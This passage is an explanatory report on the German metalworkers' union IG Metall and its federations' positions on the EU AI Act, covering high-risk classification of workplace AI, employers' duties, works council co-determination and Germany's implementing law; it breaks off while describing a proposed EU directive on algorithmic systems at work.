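# IG Metall's Position on the EU AI Act and the Regulation of AI at Work

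## IG Metall, its federations and the EU AI Act

IG Metall, the German metalworkers' union, sees the EU AI Act as progress. The Act is the EU's 2024 law on placing AI systems on the market and using them, and the union expects it to make the AI products that companies buy safer and fairer. But the union does not expect the Act to protect workers well enough, because much of the harm AI can do at work depends on how employers use the products they buy. IG Metall therefore wants stronger rights for works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees in German companies, and further legislation alongside the Act.

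IG Metall has published little on the Act under its own name. Federations it belongs to, directly or through another federation, wrote most of the detailed arguments.

### The union and the bodies that speak for it

IG Metall describes itself in *Metallforderungen* (2025), a list of demands to politicians, as the voice of employees in metalworking and electrical engineering, iron and steel, textiles and clothing, wood and plastics, information technology, and temporary agency work. Some of its roughly two million members build products that contain AI, for instance at carmakers and machine builders, while others work with software that plans or records their work.

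IG Metall's congress meets every four years, elects the board and decides the programme. The latest took place in Frankfurt in October 2023 with 421 delegates, according to IG Metall's *That was the 2023 Union Congress* (2023). Christiane Benner succeeded Jörg Hofmann as First Chair there. Hofmann had signed the foreword to the printed motions, IG Metall's *Anträge* (2023), and Benner gave the keynote on 24 October, published as *Zukunftsreferat Gewerkschaftstag 2023* (2023).

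The DGB, a confederation of eight German unions that includes IG Metall, usually speaks for its members on legislation in Berlin. When the Bundestag's digital committee held a hearing on the draft Act on 26 September 2022, the DGB submitted its *Stellungnahme zur EU-Verordnung zu Künstlicher Intelligenz des Deutschen Gewerkschaftsbundes* (2022). It argued that the Act could give companies more legal certainty and so make AI more widely acceptable in German business, where it considered the use of AI at work still rudimentary.

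IG Metall has two further channels to Brussels. The first is industriAll Europe, a federation of European manufacturing unions, which IG Metall's board calls "our umbrella organisation" in *Leitantrag 3* (2023), one of four lead motions to the 2023 congress. The second is the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which IG Metall reaches through the ETUC's members. These include national confederations such as the DGB and sectoral federations such as industriAll Europe.

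A DGB paper sets out the common position of eight unions, which organise workers in public services and education as well as industry. An industriAll Europe text has to suit unions in countries without German-style works councils. Both are good evidence of what IG Metall could support but weaker evidence of what it would have written alone or which demands it cared about most.

### Works councils and co-determination

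A works council is elected by the whole workforce and is legally separate from the union, although union members often sit on it. It may not call a strike, but it has statutory rights under the Works Constitution Act, which *Artificial intelligence, work, power imbalance and democracy* (Klengel and Wenckebach, 2021) sets out with AI in mind. The weaker rights require the employer to inform the council in good time about planned technical equipment, working procedures and staffing. The stronger right is co-determination, which means that on certain matters the employer may not go ahead until the council agrees or a conciliation committee decides the matter. For AI, the most useful of these rights is section 87(1) no. 6, a provision from the 1970s on technical devices that monitor employees. The labour courts have read it so broadly that it appears to cover any software that processes employee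 data. An employer must therefore settle the matter with the works council before introducing, for example, a program that ranks service technicians by speed.

A 2021 German reform added AI to this law. The works council's rights over the design of work now expressly cover AI, and its say over guidelines for selecting staff applies even when an algorithm produced them. The council may also call in an expert at the employer's expense when it has to assess an AI system. Klengel and Wenckebach think the first two changes largely clarify what lawyers already thought. They consider the right to an expert more important, because few councils can assess an algorithm without help.

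In practice, they report, employers often inform councils too late, and smaller companies often disregard the councils' rights altogether. The rights do not apply where no council exists, and the number of councils has been falling. Meanwhile, AI is no longer rare at work. Gerst, a policy specialist at IG Metall, reports that 27 percent of establishments use it, based on an autumn 2025 survey of works councils in 2,600 establishments.

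IG Metall wants the Works Constitution Act rewritten. The DGB and its member unions presented a complete draft in 2022, and IG Metall backed it in the lead motion, asking for more co-determination and more rights of initiative, for example on training, mobile work and staffing levels. Those examples don't include AI, but *Reform und Stärkung der Mitbestimmung*, a resolution from an IG Metall conference in Hanover in August 2023, lists AI among the changes that lawmakers could not have foreseen at the last fundamental reform in 1972.

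### How the AI Act works

The AI Act treats AI as a product. It applies to machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or content. *Maßnahmen der EU zur Regulierung von KI* (2025), by the Bundestag's research service, explains that this definition excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

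The duties then depend on the risk:

- **Prohibited practices** are illegal for everyone. They include harmful manipulation and, except for medical or safety reasons, inferring employees' emotions at work.
- **High-risk systems** may go on sale only if they meet special requirements. A system can enter this class as a safety part of a regulated product, such as a machine, or because its use appears in the Act's Annex III. Point 4 of that annex covers employment, including hiring, dismissal and the monitoring of workers.
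- **Systems with a transparency risk** carry duties of disclosure. A chatbot's users, for example, must learn that they are not dealing with a person.
- **All other systems** face hardly any requirements under the Act.

Large general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have a separate set of rules.

The EU AI Act places most obligations for high-risk systems on the provider, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The provider must manage risks over the system's whole life, examine the training data for bias, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and human oversight, and put the system through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the requirements. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has fewer duties. At work, the deployer is normally the employer. An employer can become a provider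 by putting its own name on a system, changing its intended purpose or modifying it substantially, though Klengel and Wenckebach did not expect this to be the norm.

A worker fits neither role. The 2021 draft called the deployer a "user" and defined it as whoever uses a system under their own authority, which at work means the employer. A welder whose seams are graded by an AI camera therefore had no role under the draft. The DGB complained in 2021 that the draft gave the people affected no rights of their own, a gap that the final text only partly closes.

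Other laws still apply alongside the Act. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, gives people in principle a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, and the Bundestag's researchers stress that the Act was never a complete code for AI. Workplaces therefore already have some rules, and the unions' complaint is that the Act, the only law written specifically for AI, regulates only the product.

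### Article 114 and the limits of a product law

That limit arises because the EU may legislate only where its treaties give it the power. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which lets the EU align national rules so that the internal market works. In *The German Trade Union Confederation's Position on the EU Commission's draft* (2021), the DGB welcomed the plan for an AI law but argued that Article 114 cannot be the basis for rules on labour law or co-determination, which need a different one. Article 114(2) supports this reading because it excludes provisions on "the rights and interests of employed persons" from the article's main power.

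If the Act could not contain labour law, the DGB could hardly ask for new works council powers in it. It asked instead for a clause allowing national law and collective agreements to set more specific rules for employment (the later opening clause), and for an assurance that the Act would not undermine national labour law. The alternative was a directive on AI at work, which would rest on Article 153 TFEU, the treaty's article on social policy.

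Klengel and Wenckebach, who worked at a labour law institute close to the unions, drew a bolder conclusion from the same draft. They too wanted a clause protecting collective agreements, but they also wanted the Act to include co-determination in the quality management that providers must run and in the conformity assessment. They thought the Act was an excellent opportunity for this. They did not explain how it would fit Article 114. IG Metall later took a position closer to the DGB's, treating co-determination as something to use and extend alongside the Act.

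### The legislation and the union papers

The Act took a little over three years from proposal to entry into force. The Bundestag's researchers give both of those dates, and *Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023), a motion by the CDU/CSU-Fraktion, the conservative opposition in the Bundestag, gives the date of the member states' position.

| Date | Step or document | Issued by |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Proposal for the Act | European Commission |
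| November 2021 | Position on the draft | DGB |
| 26 September 2022 | Statement for the Bundestag hearing | DGB |
| 6 December 2022 | Negotiating position | Council (member states) |
| 14 June 2023 | Negotiating position | European Parliament |
| October 2023 | Congress motion with a section on AI | IG Metall |
| 8–9 December 2023 | Political deal | Parliament and Council |
| February 2024 | Fact sheet on the Act | IG Metall |
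| 13 March and 21 May 2024 | Final votes | Parliament, then Council |
| 13 June 2024 | Signature | Parliament and Council |
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force | |

IG Metall's main document on the Act under its own name is the two-page fact sheet *Europäisches KI-Gesetz* (2024). It comes from the board's policy department and lists Gerst as the contact. It predates the final votes, so it comments on the political deal, which it dates to 10 December, rather than the finished law.

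In the fact sheet, IG Metall credits the Act with safer and fairer products, less room for misuse, clearer liability and new duties for companies that use high-risk AI, such as human oversight. Its main objection concerns risks that appear only in use, which depend on the tasks an employer gives the system, the data it processes, the conclusions managers draw from the results and how they organise work around it. The union writes that even certified AI can be used to intensify work, erode skills, take away autonomy or intrude on personal rights. It adds that AI outside the high-risk class will be overlooked.

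The DGB had made the same argument in 2021, when it doubted that a manufacturer could foresee a system's purpose in a workplace where the employer sets that purpose. This continuity is the best reason for reading the DGB's earlier papers as a guide to IG Metall's view. There is little other evidence for 2021 to 2023, because IG Metall's position on the Act is recorded through its federations, and no paper of its own on the Commission's draft is known.

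In IG Metall's *Grundsatzantrag* (2023), the basic motion to the 2023 congress, the board hoped that robots and AI would take over heavy or monotonous work, but feared replacement, overload and surveillance. In the lead motion, IG Metall promised works councils model agreements and advice on assessing new software. That section opens with the ChatGPT debate but does not mention the AI Act, which was then being negotiated in Brussels. One of the 494 other political motions before the delegates may have mentioned it. For the European election of June 2024, IG Metall's *What's at stake for workers in the European elections* leads with working hours, the minimum wage and occupational safety.

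Gerst also co-wrote *Promoting human-centred AI in the workplace* (Krzywdzinski, Gerst and Butollo, 2023), an academic article on the subject. The three call the regulation of AI a central but difficult topic for unions, because the technology is still at an early stage. This may be partly why so much of what IG Metall publishes on AI is practical help for works councils, such as the framework agreements in its *Künstliche Intelligenz*.

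The further legislation that IG Metall demands in its own name, in the lead motion and again in the fact sheet, is a German law on employee data protection. The board wanted it to ban covert and permanent surveillance, define areas of the workplace free from observation, and keep illegally obtained data out of the labour courts. The call for a European law on AI at work came from industriAll Europe, a federation to which IG Metall belongs, while the Act was still being negotiated. There is no sign that IG Metall disagreed, but neither the fact sheet nor the lead motion's section on AI contains this demand.

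## Which workplace AI counts as high-risk

The AI Act's main requirements apply only to high-risk systems, so its value to employees depends heavily on which workplace software counts as high-risk. The unions wanted the category to include almost any AI that affects employees. Lawmakers instead listed specific uses, and later allowed providers to exempt some systems with those uses.

### The employment list in the 2021 draft

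Annex III of the Commission's proposal listed employment uses, which the DGB summarised as recruitment and selection, decisions on promotion and dismissal, task allocation, and the monitoring and evaluation of performance and behaviour. The proposal classed any system intended for one of these uses as high-risk without a further test.

The DGB approved of treating work as a sensitive area but found the list of high-risk uses too short. In November 2021 it asked for the list to cover every AI system intended for decisions about starting, carrying out or ending an employment relationship. It also wanted to include AI that affects employees more generally, particularly by processing their personal data, and AI used in human-machine interaction.

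Human-machine interaction is important in the metal industry. The draft already treated AI in the safety components of machines as high-risk, and a parallel reform of EU machinery law would have required an independent body to assess such components. The DGB called this a significant step forward. But safety components exist to prevent injury, and software that sets the pace of an assembly line or tells a worker which part to pick next can make a job worse without endangering anyone.

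The DGB's criterion would have been easy to apply, but it was very broad. A tool that books desks processes employees' data, so its provider would have needed the same documentation and testing as the provider of a tool that recommends dismissals. The DGB had argued that any limits should depend on a system's effects, yet its criterion hardly distinguished between serious and trivial effects. The European Commission defends the narrower approach in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), arguing that a closed list keeps the rules proportionate and spares most systems in the listed areas an unnecessary burden.

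### Who checks the product

The unions also objected that the draft let providers of employment systems carry out their own conformity assessments, which show whether a system meets the requirements. The DGB acknowledged that such self-declarations are common in the EU's internal market, but considered them too risky for AI and demanded an independent assessment. The ETUC (2021) had asked for the same in June, at least for employment systems, because it did not think the planned assessments would be neutral.

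The DGB also objected to the Act's reliance on technical standards. The Act presumes that a provider who follows harmonised European standards meets the legal requirements, and private standards organisations write those standards. The DGB said this approach had already helped many dangerous products reach the market, but gave no figures. It wanted legislators to set the requirements for high-risk AI themselves and leave only design details to the standards organisations.

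The unions did not get independent assessment for employment systems. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require assessment by an outside body, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act and is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

The DGB warned in 2021 that the independent assessment it demanded would be a major challenge and that the supervisory bodies would need enough money and qualified staff. By 2026 the member states were late in setting up the assessment system even for the narrower class that lawmakers had chosen. The DGB's wider class, with an outside check for every system, would have needed far more capacity.

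### Parliament's test of significant risk

In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed that a system with a listed use should count as high-risk only if it also posed "a significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Commission would issue guidelines explaining when a system posed such a risk.

In *KI-Verordnung der EU (AI Act)* (2023), the DGB called the proposal unworkable. The original draft had required transparency in sensitive areas so that people could find out the risks, whereas Parliament's test required someone to know them beforehand. The DGB thought this was rarely possible, because the risk depends on how a company uses the system. One company might use a program that predicts repair times to quote delivery dates, while another might use it to put pressure on slow mechanics. For the same reason, the DGB doubted that guidelines could define a significant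 risk without referring to a specific use.

It wanted to keep the list as the only criterion. If lawmakers insisted on looking at individual systems, it proposed that employers assess the impact of every AI system for work and employment before using it. Any possible risk to health, safety or fundamental rights would then count, whether or not it was significant.

This fallback accounted for the context of use but did not fit a product law well. A provider has to know before the sale whether a system is high-risk, because the documentation, logging and human oversight must be ready by then. The employer's assessment would come later, and two employers could reach different results for the same product. The DGB's first choice, relying on the list alone, avoided this problem.

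### The four exemptions in the final Act

The final Act reverses the burden. Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use is high-risk unless its provider can show that it meets one of four conditions. The examples below come from the Commission's draft guidelines:

- **It performs a narrow procedural task**, such as scheduling job interviews.
- **It improves the result of finished human work**, such as the wording of a promotion report that a manager has already completed.
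- **It detects patterns in earlier decisions**, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it. An audit of past hiring decisions with anonymised data would qualify.
- **It only prepares an assessment**, for instance by compiling attendance records that employees entered themselves.

These exemptions do not apply to systems that profile people. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Much of the AI that worries unions profiles people in this way.

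The DGB, in *KI-Verordnung der EU* (2024), welcomed the four conditions as progress over Parliament's version because they made clearer when a risk was not significant. But it had not yet decided whether the additional test made sense, and it announced a more detailed assessment. industriAll Europe was more critical. While the Act was still pending, it complained of loopholes and said that the idea of significant harm left a lot of room for interpretation.

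The final text supports the DGB's more favourable reading. According to the European Commission's guidelines, a provider must apply the four conditions narrowly, without separately estimating how large the risk is. A tool that scores or ranks people does more than a narrow procedural task, and requiring a human to approve the result is not enough to keep it out of the high-risk class. The guidelines are still a draft, and the courts may interpret the Act differently.

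industriAll Europe's concern still applies to words such as "narrow" and "preparatory", especially as the provider is the first to interpret them. On the day of a parliamentary vote on the Act, the ETUC criticised the Commission's proposal for only requiring manufacturers to rank their own technology. The exemptions give manufacturers more discretion than that proposal did. A provider that uses one must document its reasons, show them to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. The Digital Omnibus kept these duties but reduced the information that the provider has to register.

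### What IG Metall expected to fall outside

In its February 2024 fact sheet, IG Metall hoped for safer products. Because some of its members build such products, it naturally also hoped that legal certainty would make room for innovation and new business models, and that the EU could become a world leader in trustworthy AI.

The fact sheet lists quality control, logistics and production monitoring as examples of AI uses outside the high-risk class. All three are common in the industries IG Metall organises, which helps explain the union's warning that the risks of such systems would be overlooked.

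These examples are too general to serve as a guide to the final Act, because the classification depends on a system's intended purpose, not on the department that uses it. The Commission's guidelines describe a retail or logistics company whose software assigns shifts based on punctuality, missed shifts and customer ratings, which makes the system high-risk. A system that tracks parcels and alerts only the employee in charge when one takes the wrong route is not high-risk, provided that it does not also assess performance.

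IG Metall also objected to the lighter rules for less powerful foundation models, which companies use to build other AI products. It argued that these models can also discriminate or be used for surveillance and manipulation. For workplace AI, the high-risk rules partly address this objection because they apply to the finished system. A tool sold for ranking applicants is high-risk even if it uses a less powerful model.

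The objection is stronger when a manager uses a general chatbot to compare applicants, which its provider never intended. The employer may then count as the provider, but an authority or works council would first have to discover that the chatbot was used this way.

### Three systems under both criteria

Suppose a car parts manufacturer buys three systems. One ranks job applicants, another assigns maintenance jobs to technicians, and the third uses cameras to find faulty welds.

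**The ranking tool** compares CVs with the job description and gives the recruiter a list of the most suitable people. Annex III, point 4(a), covers the analysis and filtering of applications and the evaluation of candidates. The recruiter may still choose someone else, but the ranking influences the decision, and scoring people's suitability from their personal data is profiling. The tool is therefore high-risk under both the Act and the DGB's 2021 criterion. The Act lets the provider assess the tool, while the DGB wanted an independent body to do so.

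The maintenance system is high-risk under point 4(b) if it gives the best jobs to technicians who have worked fastest or responded most quickly. The final Act covers task allocation only when it is based on individual behaviour or personal traits. The 2021 draft, in the DGB's summary, mentioned task allocation without this restriction. If the system assigns jobs only by availability, distance and required licences, the Commission would not classify it as high-risk. The DGB's criterion would still include it, because it processes employees' data to decide what they do.

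The camera system falls outside Annex III if it only checks the welds. The Digital Omnibus also clarifies that AI used solely for quality control unrelated to safety is not a safety component. The camera system would be a safety component if its failure could endanger people, for instance because it also stops a robot when a worker comes too close.

Under the DGB's criterion, the camera would probably be high-risk if welders or inspectors work with it, since the DGB wanted to include human-machine interaction. A fully automatic camera that records nothing about employees is harder to classify. It may still affect them by replacing inspectors, but the DGB did not say whether such an indirect effect was enough to make a system high-risk.

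The camera's classification changes if the manufacturer links each fault to the welder responsible and uses the results to evaluate people. A system intended for this purpose is high-risk because the Commission counts the quality of work as part of performance. A system is not high-risk if it shows the fault only to the welder, to help with the work and without pressure to produce more.

| System | Final Act | DGB's 2021 criterion |
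|---|---|---|
| Ranks applicants | High-risk | High-risk |
| Assigns jobs by speed or response time | High-risk | High-risk |
| Assigns jobs by availability, location or licence | Not high-risk | High-risk |
| Checks welds only | Not high-risk, unless it is a safety component | Probably high-risk if employees work with it |
| Uses weld quality to evaluate welders | High-risk | High-risk |

The two criteria give the same result for systems that judge people but different results for systems that organise work without judging anyone. The camera also illustrates the DGB's complaint that a manufacturer cannot foresee how an employer will use a product. A provider may sell it only for quality control, and the employer may later use it to compare welders. The employer would then become the provider of a high-risk system and have to meet the requirements itself. The original provider must help with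 documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that the product must not become a high-risk system. These rules address the DGB's complaint, but they depend on the employer recognising its new role or someone else noticing the change.

Classifying more systems as high-risk would not have removed all the harms IG Metall describes. The maintenance system could be accurate, well documented and free of bias, and still leave technicians with more jobs per shift and less say over the order in which they do them. The union's warning about certified AI therefore applies to high-risk systems too.

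### The delay to December 2027

The rules for systems listed in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 in the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The new date for high-risk AI in regulated products is 2 August 2028.

Lawmakers said they delayed the rules because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and applying the rules without them would have raised companies' costs significantly. In 2021, the DGB had objected to making the Act depend on privately written standards. The delay shows how much the Act did depend on them, although legislators might not have written detailed technical rules any faster.

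Some products will stay exempt after December 2027. The high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Lawmakers made clear that this exception covers every copy of the same type and model. If a provider sells the first copy of a ranking tool in November 2027, it can go on selling the same tool in 2029 without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but private employers have no such deadline. How many systems stay exempt will depend largely on whether ordinary software updates count as significant changes.

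The Digital Omnibus also changed the rules for machinery, an industry where many of IG Metall's members work. The union's 2024 fact sheet listed AI that affects the safety of machines among the systems covered by the Act's high-risk requirements, but those requirements will no longer apply to such AI directly. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent ones into the EU's separate Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Lawmakers want the level of protection to stay consistent, but they told the Commission to carry over only provisions on the product and its provider, not the AI Act's duties for employers.

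## Employers' duties and the room left for national rules

In 2021, the DGB concluded that rules for manufacturers would not protect employees enough without rules for using AI at work. The Commission's draft required employers to follow the manufacturer's instructions. The DGB considered this requirement inadequate because employers often decide what a system is for. The DGB wanted stronger duties for employers, rights for the people affected, and room for national rules.

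### An opening clause for employment

The DGB wanted the AI Act to include an opening clause modelled on Article 88 of the GDPR, which lets member states set more specific rules on employees' data, by law or through collective agreements. The DGB's clause would also cover agreements between an employer and a works council. Such agreements could settle how a company tests an AI system, assesses its effects on work, checks it again as it learns and intervenes when something goes wrong. The DGB also wanted employee representatives to have access to the documentation of high-risk systems.

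Parliament included an opening clause in its negotiating position of June 2023, and the DGB considered a central demand met. The clause became Article 2(11) of the final Act, which allows the EU and member states to keep or introduce rules that protect workers better when employers use AI, and to encourage or allow collective agreements that do the same. In May 2024, the DGB also read it as a call on member states to review and develop their rules on AI at work. But the clause does not require governments to adopt better rules.

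At a hearing in May 2024, Kilian Groß, who headed the Commission's unit for AI policy, said that member states may set stricter rules for employers' use of AI but not for putting AI products on the market, because that would endanger the internal market (Bundestag, *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung*, 2024). Germany could therefore require a car parts manufacturer to assess the effects of an applicant-ranking tool before using it, but could not require the tool's provider to have it independently tested before selling it. The DGB had wanted the Act itself to require such testing.

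### What the Act requires of an employer

Article 26 contains most of the duties of an employer that uses a high-risk system. The employer must follow the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it controls the input data, it must make sure they suit the system's purpose. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs for at least six months. If it has reason to suspect a serious risk, it must stop using the system and alert the provider and the authorities.

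Because of the Digital Omnibus, employers do not yet have to meet these duties. The DGB had argued in its *Stellungnahme des Deutschen Gewerkschaftsbundes zu den Entwürfen der EU-Kommission* that the Commission's drafts did not bring the improvements needed for AI at work.

German works councils already have rights at each step, many of which IG Metall explains in its guide to framework agreements on AI:

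| Step | AI Act | German law where a works council exists |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | No duty to consult employees | The employer informs and consults the council about planned AI (section 90) |
| Assessing the effects | Certain deployers assess the impact on fundamental rights (Article 27) | The council can ask for the data protection assessment (section 80) and has a say in health protection (section 87(1) no. 7) |
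| Before use | The employer informs workers' representatives and affected workers (Article 26(7)) | The council must agree to software that can monitor employees (section 87(1) no. 6) |
| During use | The employer ensures human oversight, monitors the system and keeps logs (Article 26) | The council checks that the employer obeys laws protecting employees (section 80) |
| Deciding about a person | The person can ask for an explanation (Article 86) | The council reviews proposed hirings and can ask for the applications (section 99) |

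The duty to inform adds little where a works council already exists, because it covers only high-risk systems and the council already has a right to information about any planned AI. The DGB therefore did not expect the Act to create additional duties to inform works councils.

Employees without a works council gain more, because the employer must also tell the affected workers themselves that the system will be used on them. But Article 26(7) does not let them refuse the system or negotiate its use.

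### The impact assessment

In its 2024 fact sheet, IG Metall lists an impact assessment among the duties of companies that use high-risk AI. This is wrong for most companies in the metal and electrical industry, because Article 27 mainly covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services. A city administration would have to assess how a tool for ranking applicants affects their fundamental rights, but a carmaker using the same tool would not. The DGB correctly described this limit and noted that the duty covered only a small share of deployers.

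Two other laws partly fill this gap. Article 35 of the GDPR requires a company to assess data processing in advance if the processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The German Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to assess workplace hazards, including mental strain and the design of work processes. For a system that assigns maintenance tasks, the data protection assessment might show that it stores technicians' locations for too long, while the hazard assessment might show that it leaves them too little time between tasks. Neither assessment is designed to establish whether the system will eliminate jobs or reduce the skills the work requires.

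### Explanations and complaints

Article 86 gives individuals affected by a decision based on a high-risk system the right to ask the employer what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. A technician passed over for promotion could find out whether a low performance score from the software counted against them.

IG Metall points out that recruitment software may filter out applications before anyone sees them. It wants the works council to be able to request every application, including those the software rejected, when it reviews a hiring decision. The council might then notice that the software rejects many older applicants, which no single applicant could learn from an explanation of their own case.

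The Act also lets anyone with reason to suspect a breach complain to the competent authority. These two rights largely meet the DGB's 2021 demand that affected people be able to obtain information and complain. The DGB also criticised the draft for lacking rights to claim damages and seek injunctions, and the final Act does not add them.

### The ban on inferring emotions

The Act bans inferring emotions at work, so a company may not, for example, analyse technicians' voices to find out whether they are annoyed with customers. This ban has applied since 2 February 2025, while the rules for high-risk employment systems do not apply yet.

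In 2023 the DGB welcomed Parliament's proposal to ban emotion recognition systems in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education. The final ban covers only workplaces and education, and it exempts systems introduced for medical or safety reasons. An employer might try to use the safety exemption for a camera that monitors workers for signs of stress. A works council could then use its co-determination right to question the camera's purpose and restrict the use of the results.

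The ban goes further than German works council law because it also protects employees without a works council. A works council also cannot agree to an exception.

The Act also prohibits using biometric data to infer whether someone belongs to a trade union. However, it does not contain the general ban on real-time biometric monitoring at work that the DGB demanded in 2021. Its ban on real-time biometric identification applies to law enforcement in public spaces.

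### IG Metall's proposals for works agreements

IG Metall believes that protecting employees depends above all on how a company introduces AI. In the fact sheet, it therefore calls for rules and templates for classifying risks, assessing effects and introducing systems, in addition to stronger legal protection.

The guide to framework agreements contains such templates. Jonas Grasy of the IMU Institut wrote it in close cooperation with IG Metall's policy department. Benner mentions a model text in the foreword, but Grasy warns that the guide is not a model works agreement and that each company must adapt the wording.

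Grasy advises against a separate procedure for AI, because suppliers are adding AI to ordinary software and the two are hard to tell apart. Under the proposed wording, the employer describes every new system on a standard form, and the council normally has four weeks to say whether it needs more information. The employer may set up a test system but may not put the product into regular use until both sides have signed the form.

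Some of the clauses go well beyond the Act:

- **Impact assessment:** Employer and council agree that every AI system processing employees' personal data needs a data protection assessment, with exceptions only by agreement. They also review the workplace hazards. This would give employees in private companies part of what Article 27 does not.
- **Exemptions from the high-risk class:** An employer that considers a listed system exempt must discuss this with the council.
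- **Proof of compliance:** For a high-risk system, the employer shows the council that the product meets the Act's requirements. Under the Act, the provider has to prove this to the authorities. The employer would need the evidence from its supplier, and would be wise to ask for it before signing the purchase contract.

The guide also proposes risk classes for the workplace, based on the severity and likelihood of harm. The criteria include pay, career prospects, health and personality rights. A system that assigns maintenance jobs by location could receive a high rating if it overloads technicians, even though the Commission would not classify it as high-risk under the Act. The classes address IG Metall's concern that companies will overlook the risks of AI outside the Act's high-risk category.

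Under one clause, the council is treated as having consented to any update that does not change the type or extent of the processing of employees' personal data. This leaves a gap, because a new version of a ranking tool could use the same data and produce very different rankings. The council would need a further clause to ensure that it can review such a change before it takes effect.

A works council can insist on an agreement where it has co-determination rights, but it cannot impose this wording on its own. Some of the proposals also go beyond those rights, such as giving the council the final say on whether a product counts as AI. Grasy acknowledges that this works only if the employer accepts the council as a competent negotiating partner, which not every employer does.

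The delay to the Act makes such agreements more useful. The guide, written when August 2026 was still the starting date, recommends writing the Act's requirements into works agreements before the Act makes them binding. A company that does so can protect its employees before December 2027.

### The dispute over further German rules

Works agreements help only employees who have a works council, so the DGB also wants legislation. Oliver Suchy, who headed its policy department, presented three proposals at the Bundestag hearing in May 2024.

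Suchy wanted employers to carry out a workplace impact assessment before they use AI. They would have to discuss with employees and their representatives what the system should optimise and how it would affect jobs, workload, training and monitoring. He also called for co-determination throughout the process, starting before the employer introduces the system, because a learning system can change after the works council has approved it. His third proposal was an employee data protection law, which he thought would help with the conflicting aims that AI assistance systems often create.

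Suchy said that pioneering companies already worked in this way but that voluntary guidelines would not reach most medium-sized businesses. The pioneers' example shows that such procedures are possible, but it is weaker evidence of what they would cost a small company without its own lawyers or data specialists. Suchy gave no estimate of that cost.

Nicole Büttner-Thiel of the German Startup Association saw little need for national legislation, arguing that most founders aim for the whole European market and that differing national rules would hinder them. Her argument is strong against national product rules, which the Act already largely prevents, but weaker against duties for employers, because a provider could still sell the same product in every country. German customers might ask for more documentation, though, which would take the provider some time and money to produce.

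The main business federations have concentrated on other questions. The employers' confederation (BDA) explains in its *EU AI Act* (2024) what the new rules mean for companies, and describes them as uniform rules for providers and for the use of AI. The Federation of German Industries (BDI) commented on the bill to implement the Act in its *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). It called for lean supervision and for national fines limited to what enforcement requires, and opposed stricter checks on companies in Germany than on those elsewhere in the EU. It did not discuss co-determination or the opening clause, so its statement does not directly answer the unions' proposals.

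### Germany's implementing law

Germany's law implementing the AI Act does not use the opening clause. *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), dated 22 July 2026, names the competent authorities, supports innovation and sets fines. It does not introduce the workplace impact assessment or the additional co-determination that the DGB had proposed.

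The law makes the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for networks such as electricity and telecommunications, responsible for most workplace AI. Employees can also send complaints there. In 2021, the DGB had suggested new agencies for AI at work, with expertise in data protection, occupational safety, discrimination and relations between unions and employers. The unions obtained a smaller role through a new coordination centre at the Bundesnetzagentur, which must regularly involve them, along with business, researchers and civil society.

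Under the Bundesgesetzblatt text, an employer that fails to provide an explanation required by Article 86 risks a fine of up to €50,000. The same maximum applies to a missing impact assessment under Article 27. Public bodies are the main group that must carry out these assessments, but the authorities may not fine them, so the penalty for a missing assessment can affect only the private companies covered by Article 27.

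The Bundestag adopted a resolution together with the law on 11 June 2026, published as *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). In the resolution, it welcomes the aim of an innovation-friendly framework with little bureaucracy and asks the government to check the quality of the Bundesnetzagentur's advice. The resolution provides for talks every six months with representatives of public administration, business, civil society and science, but does not mention unions by name. It contains no request on worker protection.

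Article 2(11) allows member states to keep laws that are more favourable to employees, so the Act does not displace German works councils' existing co-determination rights or the provisions on AI that Germany added in 2021. The new duties Suchy proposed would require further legislation, for example in the Works Constitution Act or an employee data protection law.

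## The demand for a separate EU directive on algorithmic systems at work

German legislation would protect employees only in Germany. In their papers, the federations to which IG Metall belongs also call for an EU directive on algorithmic systems at work, which would set minimum standards that every member state must write into its own law.

### From a better AI Act to a separate law

The ETUC first tried to improve the AI Act itself. In a 2021 letter to members of the European Parliament, *European Trade Union Confederation Assessment of the AI regulation*, it complained that the Commission's draft ignored the workplace. It wanted the Act to treat every AI system at work as high-risk and to make workers' existing rights to information, consultation and participation a condition of compliance.

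Eighteen months later, the ETUC (2022) no longer expected the Act to protect workers effectively. In a resolution of 6 December 2022, it blamed the Act's weak protections and its legal basis, Article 114 TFEU, and called for a separate directive based on Article 153.

industriAll Europe called for a dedicated legal instrument in June 2023. Parliament had just voted to make employers consult workers and unions before introducing AI, but industriAll Europe thought that even this version fell short.

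Negotiators dropped the consultation duty, and the final Act mentions consultation only in a recital, an introductory passage that creates no duty of its own. industriAll Europe criticised this in a statement on the nearly finished Act, apparently written between the political deal of December 2023 and the Act's adoption in May 2024. The statement listed seven demands for a directive, all of which the ETUC had already set out in more detail in its resolution.

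### How the directive would work

The ETUC wants the directive to cover algorithmic systems, whether or not they use AI, if they process workers' data or affect their employment. It would therefore cover a program that assigns maintenance jobs by location and licence, even if it only followed fixed rules. The ETUC accepts that the level of protection may depend on how much AI a system contains.

For such a program, the procedure would look like this:

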